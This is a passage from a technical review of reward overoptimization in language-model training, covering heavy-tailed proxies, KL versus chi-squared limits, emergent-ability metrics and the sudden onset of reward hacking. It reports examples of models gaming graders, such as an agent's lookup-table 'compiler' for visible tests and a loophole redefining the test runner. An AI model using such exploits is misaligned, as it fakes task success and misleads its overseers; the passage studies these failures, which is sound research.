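The limit σ√(2K) depends on rewards being normally distributed, or at least on extreme values being very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the starting policy's proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any given average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy.

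The proof constructs such a policy by raising the chance of an output scoring above a high cutoff t to c/t and slightly scaling down the chances of the other outputs. Outputs above t then contribute at least t · (c/t) = c to the average score, however large t is. The change adds about (c/t) · log((c/t)/P(t)) to the divergence, where P(t) was the chance of scoring above t under the starting policy. Under a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

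The table applies this to invented proxy scores that exceed t with probability 1/t³ and average 1.5 at the start, with c = 10.

| Cutoff t | Chance above t at the start | Chance above t afterwards | Average proxy reward afterwards | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.02 |

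Replacing the 10 with 1,000 would raise the average to about 1,500, and the divergence would still shrink to zero as the cutoff moved farther out. With a thinner tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), the original construction with 10 has a divergence of about 10 nats however far out the cutoff lies.

In the last row, 99.9% of outputs are distributed as before. If true quality has a light tail, its average returns to that of the starting policy despite the gain in proxy reward. A KL axis cannot show where this failure begins, because all of it happens at KL values near zero.

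Kwa and colleagues prove only that these policies exist. Ordinary training may not find them, and the team thought it more likely that proxy reward and divergence would grow together. They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. Scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot looked mostly light-tailed, and those for the chatbot texts, the more realistic test, were roughly normal. They then ran an automated search for token strings that the larger model would score highly. The best string it found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would diverge from the chatbot by 13 nats, for a gain in average reward of about 0.02.

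This is fair evidence that the constructed failure could not be produced with those two models. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and the team warned that future sources of reward might have heavier tails. An agent rewarded with trading profit already faces a heavy-tailed distribution.

Light tails do not guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error has a light tail and is independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, which Kwa's team attributes to errors that depend on quality. Suppose quality is normally distributed, and the proxy is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for ordinary ones. Strong selection then mostly returns ordinary outputs whose errors inflate their scores, and average quality rises by at most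 one standard deviation.

### Distance without direction

When scores are bounded, KL limits how much proxy error can grow, but a policy can diverge a lot without harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a counterexample in which the method that can move the policy about twenty times as far is less exploitable. The example starts with three equally likely answers, all worthless, and a proxy that wrongly scores the middle one 1, so the average overestimate is 0.33. One method can raise the first answer's probability to 70%, which moves the policy 0.280 nats and cuts the overestimate to 0.15. Another can raise the middle answer's probability to 40%, which moves the policy only 0.013 nats but increases the overestimate to 0.40.

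True quality is constant in that example, but it declines in the paper's other illustration. This one fixes a starting policy over five answers and the true quality of each, then compares two proxies. One overrates two rare, poor answers, and the other overrates the most common answer, which is worthless. Under the first proxy, quality rises from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68 at best-of-8, about 1.1 nats of KL from the starting policy, then falls toward 0.10. Under the second, quality falls from the first extra draw. The peak's position on the KL axis here depends entirely on which answers the proxy misjudges.

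### What a rare exploit costs

Suppose an exploit has a 1 in 10,000 chance under the starting policy and a higher proxy score than any other output. A policy that produces it half of the time and otherwise behaves as before has a divergence of

0.5 · log(0.5/0.0001) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9999) ≈ 3.9 nats

If each draw has a 0.0001 chance of being the exploit, best-of-n returns the exploit half of the time when 1 − 0.9999ⁿ = 0.5, which takes about 6,930 draws. For that n, the formula log n − (n−1)/n gives a KL divergence of 7.8 nats, twice the minimum of 3.9 nats needed to raise the exploit's probability to one half.

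The formula generally gives only an upper bound, but it is almost exact here if the ordinary outputs all have different scores. The extra 3.9 nats come from selection among ordinary outputs rather than from hacking. When none of the 6,930 draws is the exploit, best-of-n still returns the highest-scoring ordinary output, which the starting policy would rarely produce. Both policies hack at the same rate, so a threshold defined as a 50% hacking rate falls at two different KL values.

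The number of draws isn't a universal measure of pressure either. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) study soft best-of-n, which picks one of n draws at random, with probabilities that favor higher proxy scores by an adjustable amount. If that amount is zero, every draw is equally likely to be picked, so even 1,000 draws apply no pressure.

KL also charges little for making a rare output fairly common. The chi-squared divergence charges far more:

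χ² = Σ π₀(y) · (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)²

Chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative change in each output's probability over the starting policy, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the new policy. The table shows both measures for the same exploit, assuming training raises the exploit's probability directly and scales down the probabilities of all other outputs by the same factor.

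| New share of the exploit | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 100 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 2,500 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 10,000 |

Raising a common answer's probability from 50% to 100% produces a KL divergence of 0.69 nats and a χ² divergence of 1. Raising the exploit's probability from 0.01% to 1% produces about the same χ² divergence, but the KL divergence is almost twenty times as large for the common answer.

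*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that the highest probability an output can reach under a fixed KL budget shrinks only like 1/log(1/δ) as its starting probability δ falls, while under a fixed χ² budget it shrinks like √δ. With a budget of 1 on each measure, an exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 can reach about 16% under KL and 1% under χ². One that starts at 1 in a million can reach 9.5% under KL but only 0.1% under χ².

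Nobody can check a reward model thoroughly on outputs that the starting policy almost never writes. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that χ² measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over from the starting policy to a new one, and that KL does not. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average absolute error under the new policy is at most its root-mean-square error under the starting policy times √(1 + χ²).

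Suppose the proxy overrates the exploit by 10 points and scores everything else perfectly. Its root-mean-square error under the starting policy is only 0.1. A policy that produces the exploit 10% of the time has an average error of 1 point, with a KL divergence of only 0.6 nats from the starting policy. Its χ² divergence is about 100, which limits the average error to 0.1 · √101, or about 1, so the χ² limit is nearly exact in this case.

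Huang and colleagues conclude that KL penalties are too weak to prevent overoptimization. Under a KL penalty, training can multiply an output's probability by up to about e^(R/β), where R is the reward's range and β is the penalty's strength. Under the mixed penalty they propose, which adds χ² to KL, the factor is at most about 1 + R/β. When R/β is 10, the limit is about 22,000 under KL and about 11 under the mixed penalty.

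χ² is also the natural unit for one common training method, in which engineers keep the outputs that pass some test and train the model to imitate them. Russo proves that the result is exactly the policy that gains the most, to a first approximation, within a certain χ² budget. For a single decision, the relative gain in the pass rate equals the χ² distance moved. If two equally likely options pass 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round moves the policy by a χ² of 0.0001 and lifts the pass rate from 50% to 50.005%.

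Russo also treats the pass mark as a proxy. In an example with one reliably good option and 99 mediocre but volatile ones, raising the mark improves true performance at first. At very high marks, the method favors volatile options because only their occasional extreme scores still pass, and true performance falls below its starting level.

These results make χ² the better guide to how far a reward model can be trusted, but it has drawbacks as a general measure of pressure. Like KL, it ignores direction. The policy that learned to always open with the same one of eight greetings reaches a χ² of 7 without getting better or worse. χ² also grows very quickly with the length of the text. If training shifts each of 500 independent tokens by a χ² of 0.02, the KL of the whole answer is only about 5 nats, while its χ² is about 20,000.

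For best-of-n with no ties, χ² is (n−1)²/(2n−1), which is close to n/2 for large n. Plotting against KL or χ² is therefore nearly the same as plotting against n on a logarithmic or a linear axis, respectively. The same rare exploit looks sudden on the logarithmic axis and gradual on the linear one. So a good theoretical argument for χ² as a safety limit doesn't settle which axis shows the true pace of failure.

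### Model size and capability

Pan and colleagues counted model size as a form of optimization power because a larger network can represent more policies. However, more pressure moves a policy along its quality curve, while a larger model starts with a different curve.

A change in model capability can move a Goodhart threshold even when optimization pressure stays the same. Suppose a more capable model knows more tricks, so a rare exploit's starting chance is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Best-of-n then returns the exploit half of the time at 69 draws instead of about 6,930, and direct reweighting to the same rate takes 1.6 nats instead of 3.9. A plot against model size could show a threshold between these two models even though the experimenters applied identical pressure to both. Greater capability could also raise the threshold or remove it, because the more capable model's honest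 answers might be good enough to outscore the exploit.

Training models of different sizes with the same settings does not hold pressure constant. Gao and colleagues' larger policy moved less per step than the smaller one, and Rafailov and colleagues' smallest model drifted farther than the others under the same penalty. A plot against model size therefore combines the effects of at least two differences, in the models' abilities and in how far training moved them.

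*SpecBench* varied both capability and pressure on the same programming tasks, but did not test every combination of the two. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. In a database task, agents can see separate tests for joining tables and for grouping rows, while a hidden test may require both in one query.

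The benchmark ranks models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Stronger models tend to have smaller hacking gaps, probably partly because they are more skilled, not more honest. A weak agent may write separate features in good faith but fail to make them work together, and this failure would be measured as hacking. In other cases the agent was clearly exploiting the tests, as when one wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers to the visible tests.

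The benchmark varied pressure by giving agents more rounds to revise their code against the visible tests. The typical gap never vanished, and for two of the three coding agents it rose late in the search. At the 90th percentile, the gap often grew as the search went on. The gap also grew with task size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. So the gap narrowed with greater capability but persisted or widened with more search.

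To study pressure using model size, researchers would have to train models of each size against the same proxy to several levels of divergence and compare the whole curves. Gao and colleagues did this for two sizes.

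## Whether abrupt changes survive continuous metrics

If a change looks abrupt only because of a pass-or-fail metric, it should become gradual when researchers score the same outputs on a continuous metric. That happened when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored outputs from GPT-3 and LaMDA. Teams testing other models have often found that the abrupt change remains, although sometimes as a corner in the curve rather than a jump.

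### A corner at the same loss on every metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 language models from scratch on one mixture of English and Chinese text. The models ranged from 300 million to 32 billion parameters and from 33 billion to 3 trillion training tokens. The researchers plotted the models' scores on twelve sets of questions against pretraining loss, the average loss per token on the training text.

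On eight test sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of school math problems in English and in Chinese. On these, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb.

The team rescored the two multiple-choice exams with the probability the model gave the correct option and with the Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all four options. Both measures turned at the same loss as accuracy.

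The Brier score was already improving before that point, but Du and colleagues argue that the early improvement had nothing to do with the questions. A model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75, which is much better. Both ignore the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model can tell right options from wrong ones, and the models reached that only after the loss fell below 2.2.

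Du and colleagues think the same problem affects the LaMDA plots in the 2023 paper. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat random guessing on the four rescored tasks, and the smooth curves mostly show small models becoming less confident in wrong answers. Mengzhou Xia and colleagues had reported a similar smooth trend in the probability of correct options. The probability of wrong options rose along with it, and the two separated only late in training, so a continuous metric can be smooth because it tracks something other than the ability being tested.

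This is good evidence that pass marks do not explain every case, but not evidence of a jump. Du and colleagues describe the scores as climbing gradually after the turn. The plots also do not show whether the turn is a true corner or a smooth bend after a very slow start. C-Eval has 1,346 questions, so a guessing model's accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, and a real gain of one point would be invisible. The team did not try continuous metrics on the math problems, where exact-match scoring could still account for the flat stretch.

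### Loss as the horizontal axis

When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes and training lengths fell on a single curve, whereas plotting against training compute gave separate curves for most tasks. Loss therefore lines up different runs, as a good measure of optimization pressure should. The result also suggests that an apparent minimum size for an ability is partly a minimum amount of learning. For example, a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text.

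Accuracy starts to climb at a corner whether it is plotted against model size or loss, because for a fixed amount of text the loss falls smoothly as models grow. But the choice of axis changes how sudden the climb looks. Suppose the loss is 1.6 plus an amount that halves with every tenfold increase in model size, and that accuracy stays at 25% until the loss falls to 2.2, then rises 10 points for each further drop of 0.1.

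| Parameters | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.80 | 25% |
| 1 billion | 2.20 | 25% |
| 10 billion | 1.90 | 55% |
| 100 billion | 1.75 | 70% |
| 1 trillion | 1.68 | 78% |

Accuracy is flat and then rises in a straight line when plotted against loss. When plotted against the logarithm of size, it gains 30 points in one step and then levels off, which looks much more like a breakthrough.

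Loss also has limits as an axis. Its value depends on the training text and on how the model splits text into tokens, so the 2.2 figure does not apply to other model families. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, and it can fall smoothly while particular skills appear one at a time.

### Criticisms of the 2023 plots

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) dispute the GPT-3 results too. They argue that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 gets one token wrong but misses by 7,000. The objection is fair, but measuring numerical error instead wouldn't make the jump reappear. If the chance of getting each digit right rises smoothly with model size, the average numerical error also changes smoothly.

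Berti and colleagues also object to a change of scale. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions and showed that accuracy improved smoothly, but they plotted it on a logarithmic vertical axis. A rise from under 10% to nearly 100% between neighboring models looks unremarkable on that axis, and Berti and colleagues ask why it should not count as a jump.

The best reply is that this axis follows from the theory. If accuracy is p^L, its logarithm is the answer's length times the logarithm of p, so the logarithmic axis shows the quantity that should be smooth. Berti and colleagues cite an example consistent with this. On three-digit addition, models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. If each answer has three equally hard, independent tokens, the chance of getting one token right is 22%, 43% and 93%. Per tenfold increase in size, that chance rises by about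 64 points between the first two models and about 44 points between the last two, so it doesn't rise faster where accuracy jumps. But many curves would fit three data points, and Berti and colleagues rightly object that the 2023 paper gives no statistical test of how well its formula matches the data. The logarithmic plot is also a poor guide to when a model becomes useful, since users care about the difference between 8% and 80%.

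Berti and colleagues also question the cut-off for the emergence score. Schaeffer and colleagues counted a curve as emergent if it scored above 100, while Berti and colleagues would also count scores between 20 and 100. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5, below even their looser cut-off.

A problem with the emergence score is that it depends heavily on how flat the curve is before it rises. Models that score 1.0%, 1.1%, 1.2% and 14% get an emergence score of 130, even though the last step is only about 13 points. The finding that few BIG-Bench metrics show emergence is therefore weak evidence that large jumps are rare. The evidence from rescored LaMDA outputs does not depend on this score, but it covers only four tasks, and Berti and colleagues note that one of these showed no jump on the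 original metric either.

The survey lists tasks where a sharp rise remained under partial credit, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. Some of these could be the chance results that Schaeffer and colleagues expected. The rise in translation could also come from the usual metric, BLEU, which gives partial credit but takes the geometric mean of the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four. If each word matches independently with probability p, the score is about p^2.5, so doubling p multiplies it by almost six.

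A result by Gu and colleagues, which the survey also describes, is harder to attribute to the choice of metric. They trained models on web text mixed with a small share of invented biographies and measured the loss on the biographical facts. Below a critical share, the models memorized essentially nothing, even after training on each fact thousands of times. This transition appears in the loss itself, so no later scoring step could have created it.

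*Understanding AI from the Inside* cites Wu and Lo's 2025 paper on U-shaped and inverted-U scaling as further evidence that sharp transitions appear in continuous measures. But if that scaling comes from opposing trends on easy and hard items, the total can turn sharply even when neither trend does.

### Training runs that fall into two groups

Most plots of ability against model size show one training run per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

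Exact match might have created the two groups by turning small differences into success or failure, so the team replaced it with the highest loss on any token in the answer, averaged over all answers. This is a natural continuous counterpart because an exact match depends on the worst token. The runs still formed two groups under the new metric, which cannot add a jump of its own because the largest of several continuous quantities is itself continuous.

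The team found the same thing in a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 language model. They randomly reset its last attention layer and output layer 80 times, each time continuing training on news articles mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some runs ended near 0% on MMLU because they never learned to answer in the required format, while the others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The loss on the correct answers also fell into separate groups, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). The ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak across runs of the same kind. The successful runs had mostly learned the answer format, so this is not a sudden gain in knowledge.

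With only one seed per model size, chance can determine whether a plot shows a breakthrough, as it could with Pan and colleagues' simulated agents. Zhao and colleagues could get either sudden breakthroughs or fairly steady rises by choosing among their seeds.

Averaging can make abrupt changes look gradual. If ten runs each switch from a skill level of 0 to 1, one at each stage from 1 to 10, the average rises by 0.1 per stage, though no run ever has a skill level between 0 and 1. But the most common outcome flips from failure to success around stage 5. Similarly, in Zhao and colleagues' addition task, the most common accuracy jumped at a certain size while the mean rose more smoothly.

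A smooth mean therefore does not show that individual runs are smooth. The variance across runs is more informative. For a score between 0 and 1 with mean m, the variance can be at most m(1−m), and it reaches that limit only if every run scores 0 or 1. If ten runs all improved gradually together, the variance would be near zero.

Evidence against abrupt changes calls for the same caution. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. An average over so many differently trained models would probably look smooth even if individual model families improved abruptly.

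Two groups of runs do not always mean two kinds of model, though. If the runs' log-odds of answering correctly vary widely but continuously, converting them to probabilities pushes most runs toward 0 or 1 and creates two peaks. An empty gap between the groups remains under any continuous, increasing change of scale, but a dip in the number of runs between them may not. Runs also do not always diverge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a comparison of fifty pretraining runs in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages, although some runs differed substantially.

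Zhao and colleagues also identify a threshold that is visible only across multiple runs. With fewer than three layers, no run learned to add longer numbers. At three layers, some runs suddenly succeeded, though it took considerably more layers for most runs to succeed. The researchers interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity that the task requires. Because depth changes only in whole layers, nobody can vary it finely enough to test whether the change is a true jump.

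### Abrupt changes within a single run

Researchers have to follow one model through training to see how quickly it changes, because comparing finished runs does not show this. Some of the clearest transitions come from such studies.

A well-known example involves induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that whatever followed it will come next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how researchers measured the benefit of earlier context by comparing the loss on a text's 500th token with the loss on its 50th. This measure is continuous, yet it changed sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, as the induction heads formed. The overall loss showed only a small bump.

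*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) directly tests the metric argument on BERT, an older language model from Google. During training, BERT abruptly began to direct its attention along grammatical links between words. The original measure counted how often the grammatically correct word received the most attention. The transition remained clear on a continuous measure of the amount of attention on that word, and on a grammar test with a similar continuous score. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, suppressing this attention pattern delayed the grammatical ability that normally followed it, which ties the transition to a mechanism inside the model.

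Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for transitions that a smooth loss curve might hide. Their method splits the change in loss by individual example and by the direction in which the model's weights moved, then groups examples whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction. In a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping by ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the sums that required carrying a 1. At most 51% of the sums in any group involved a carry, compared with 97% with their method. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups that matched grammatical patterns, and some of these changed suddenly while the ordinary loss remained smooth.

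This supports the idea that a smooth average can consist of many separate steps, but it is weaker evidence that the steps are sharp. The paper dates a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and every curve has such a moment, however gentle it is. The count of hidden breakthroughs, 36% of groups in the addition task, therefore reflects when groups changed and not how abruptly. The result also depends on the choice of directions, and the models had at most 40 million parameters.

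Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, offer weaker evidence. They trained a tiny model to write Shakespeare one character at a time and saw a transition in word statistics that the loss curves did not show. But one of their measures, the number of correctly spelled words, uses the all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues warned about, because a word is correct only if every character is.

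A continuous measure can change sharply even when no part of the model does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments in which many attention heads developed gradually and their combined effect produced the abrupt change.

### What carries over to proxy failure

The averaging problem also applies here, and it has an extra consequence because gold reward can fall as well as rise. Suppose ten reinforcement learning runs start at quality 1, and each gains 0.2 per stage until it finds an exploit, when its quality drops to zero and stays there. One run collapses at each stage.

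| Stage | Runs collapsed | Quality of the other runs | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 7 | 2.4 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 9 | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 10 | none left | 0 |

The mean forms a smooth arch that peaks between stages 2 and 3, although no run has a smooth peak and most are still improving at that point. At stage t, the mean is 1 + t · (0.1 − 0.02t), so the gain has the same form as Gao and colleagues' equation for best-of-n. An equation of this kind can therefore fit the mean well even if every run fails abruptly. Best-of-n involves no training runs, but averaging over prompts could have the same effect there.

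Zhao and colleagues found a related pattern in a counting task. As they widened the network, mean accuracy fell and then rose again because the share of successful runs did the same, while the accuracy of the successful runs improved throughout. A dip in mean gold reward could likewise come from more runs failing, with no change in how well the others worked. Researchers can check this by plotting each run separately.

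The argument about guessing applies less well to gold reward. In an exam, the guessing score separates having an ability from lacking it, so Du and colleagues could use it to dismiss early gains in the Brier score. Gold reward has no such floor. It starts at the initial policy's level, and only its peak marks the start of failure. The hacking rate does have a floor at zero, which makes it the closest counterpart to an emergent ability, but it is a thresholded metric. For a known exploit, researchers could instead track the probability that the policy assigns to it, even before it appears in any sample.

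The nearest counterpart to the loss axis is proxy reward, since training optimizes it directly. But Gao and colleagues' two methods followed different curves when plotted against proxy reward, so proxy reward does not summarize a policy the way loss seems to summarize Du and colleagues' models.

The largest difference between the two fields is that researchers who study emergent abilities know the right answer to each question and disagree only about how to score responses. In most overoptimization experiments, the gold reward is the output of another model, which can misjudge the unusual outputs that heavy optimization produces. If that model fails to detect a new trick, the curve may not show a sudden change in behavior. It can also penalize a harmless change in style, and the curve can then show a collapse that people would not notice.

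Replacing a hacking rate with mean gold reward therefore changes both the form of the metric and the judge. A cleaner test would keep the judge fixed and compare the mean gold reward with the share of outputs above some gold score. Repeating the comparison with a second gold model or a panel of people could show whether the shape of the curve depends on the judge.

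## Why reward hacking appears suddenly during training

When researchers train a policy on a flawed reward and plot its hacking rate against the training step, the rate typically stays near zero for much of the run and then climbs to a majority of outputs within a few dozen steps. Small samples hide the start of this rise, but even a perfectly measured hacking rate can appear to jump while the policy changes gradually.

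### A steady rise in log-odds

A language model gives each possible next token a score and exponentiates the scores to get probabilities. Adding a fixed amount to one option's score therefore multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. This makes log-odds a natural scale for following an exploit with probability p:

log-odds = log( p / (1 − p) )

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 1 in 10,000 has log-odds of about −9.2. Suppose an exploit starts at 1 in 10,000 and each training step raises its log-odds by 0.1.

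| Step | Log-odds | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.2 | 0.01% |
| 23 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 46 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 70 | −2.2 | 10% |
| 92 | 0 | 50% |
| 114 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 138 | 4.6 | 99% |

Suppose a model starts out using an exploit in 1 of every 10,000 responses, and each training step raises the log-odds of hacking by 0.1. The hacking rate reaches only 1% by step 46, then 50% by step 92. The climb from 10% to 90% always takes 4.4 units of log-odds, which is 44 steps at this pace. An exploit that starts at 1 in a million would reach 50% later, at step 138, but its climb would be just as steep. On a plot of a 1,000-step run, those 44 steps take up about 4% of the width, so the climb looks almost vertical.

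### Learning from rare samples

The constant rise is an assumption. Plain policy gradient, the simplest form of reinforcement learning, gives a much sharper cliff.

Consider a policy that either does the task honestly or uses an exploit that earns Δ more reward. Let θ be the exploit's log-odds, so its probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The average reward is the honest reward plus pΔ. The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1−p), so a training step of size η changes the log-odds by

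η · Δ · p(1−p)

The factor p(1−p) appears because the policy learns only from outputs it produces, and it rarely receives the extra reward if it almost never hacks. At p = 0.0001, the log-odds of hacking rise 2,500 times more slowly than at p = 0.5.

The waiting time comes from adding up the time spent at each value of θ, which is proportional to 1/(p(1−p)) = 2 + e^θ + e^(−θ). Integrating this from a starting value θ₀ up to 0 gives

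time to reach 50% = ( e^(−θ₀) − e^(θ₀) − 2θ₀ ) / (ηΔ)

The bracket is about 10,017 when the hacking rate starts at 1 in 10,000 and about 108 when it starts at 1%. So when the rate starts at 1 in 10,000, about 99% of the time it takes to reach 50% passes before it reaches 1%. The table compares the two learning rules.

| Hacking rate | Time needed, constant rise in log-odds | Time needed, plain policy gradient |
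|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25% of the wait for 50% | 90% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 76% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 124% | 100.1% |

Under plain policy gradient, an exploit that starts out a hundred times rarer than another takes about a hundred times as long to reach 50%. If its log-odds rise at a constant rate instead, it takes only 1.5 times as long.

The log-odds curve also bends sharply under the plain rule, so converting to log-odds doesn't straighten the curve of every smooth process. But the policy still passes through every intermediate hacking rate, and neither its rewards nor its learning rule changes along the way.

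### Predicting when hacking takes over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tested how well a model of this kind predicts real training runs. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems whose grading had a known loophole. The main loophole let the model define its own version of the function that runs the tests. They collected 325 runs under 33 recipes, each specifying the starting model, the order of the training problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the outputs hack.

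Their simulator does not model the network's parameters. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step it draws a batch of outputs from these probabilities and updates the log-odds. Leaving out a smoothing term, the change since the start of training, D, follows

new D = old D + step size · (A · old D + b)

The batch determines A and b, and hacking one problem can raise the log-odds of hacking others. If A were zero and b constant, the log-odds would rise by the same amount at each step, as in the first table.

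The team fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, used it to predict the larger model's median onset on eight unseen recipes, and then ran each recipe ten times to check. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average, and their rank correlation with the actual onsets was 0.85. Estimating the onset from five runs of the larger model on the target recipe itself was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67, because repeated runs of one recipe differ so much.

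The 11.3% average slightly understates the simulator's error. For one recipe, with a low learning rate, both methods had zero error, probably because none of those runs reached the 50% mark, in which case the team's rule sets the onset to the final step. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9%. The eight recipes also share one loophole and draw on the same problems as the reference runs, so the test does not show that the method would work on a new exploit.

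Still, the result is good evidence for the log-odds explanation in this setting. The simulator has no built-in critical point or switch, yet it predicts late, steep takeovers from gradual updates to probabilities. It could miss a switch in the network, since the team compared it with repeated training runs rather than with a rival theory.

Luck in sampling explains part of the variation between repeated runs. A typical step in these experiments draws 256 outputs. If each output has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an exploit, the policy produces the exploit about once every 39 steps. It has a 23% chance of appearing in the first 10 steps and an 8% chance of not appearing in the first 100. Two identical runs can therefore start learning the exploit many steps apart.

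### Why the starting rate does not fix the onset

Deng and colleagues found that one policy took longer to reach the 50% mark than another that hacked less at the start. Policies with the same starting point also reached it at very different times under different recipes. The log-odds of exploits therefore do not all rise at the same speed. If they did, the policy that hacked most at the start would reach the mark first.

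If an exploit's log-odds rise at a constant rate, the number of steps it takes to reach 50% is its starting distance from zero log-odds divided by that rate. Starting at a probability of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 shortens the distance by only a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the rarer exploit's log-odds rise by 0.1 per step and the more common one's by 0.05, the rarer exploit reaches 50% at step 92 and the more common one at step 138.

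How quickly reward hacking spreads depends on how often honest attempts succeed. Deng and colleagues trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem. To set how strongly training reinforces each attempt, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from that attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose each of 16 attempts either passes or fails, and one passes by hacking. If the other 15 fail, the hack gets a weight of √15, or about 3.9. If eight of the others pass honestly, its weight drops to about 0.9, and if all 15 do, it drops to zero.

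This fits two patterns in the experiments. Training on easy problems first, a common practice, made hacking start sooner than many other orderings did. The team suggests this is because the hard problems then come late in the run, when few honest solutions compete with the hacks. Hacking also started sooner with more attempts per problem. With 64 attempts instead of 16, the policy is more likely to find a rare exploit, and a single hack among failures gets a weight of about 7.9 instead of 3.9.

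The team used the simulator to choose four orderings meant to delay hacking. In real training runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average under these orderings than under four standard ones. A delay that large is hard to reconcile with the idea that hacking begins after a fixed amount of training.

An exploit's early growth also depends on whether it tends to appear in good answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments that added a known bias to an AI judge, such as a bonus for self-praise or for certain words. It compares the odds of finding the rewarded feature in good answers with the odds in poor answers over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. On an instruction-following dataset, the odds ratios for three biases were 0.53, 0.86 and 1.09, and hacking began at steps 478, 301 and 116, respectively. On a medical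 dataset, the ratios were 0.57, 0.91 and 1.02, and hacking began at steps 460, 91 and 68. Training on the real task apparently made some shortcuts more common along with good answers and made others less common. Higher ratios went with earlier hacking on both datasets, but the evidence comes from only six runs.

The shortcuts also spread at different speeds after onset. In five of the six runs, the shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was a bias toward a strict output format. The untrained model could produce that format only 66% of the time when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A behavior that the model performs unreliably earns less reward per attempt, so its log-odds should rise more slowly.

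### Hacking that disappears and returns

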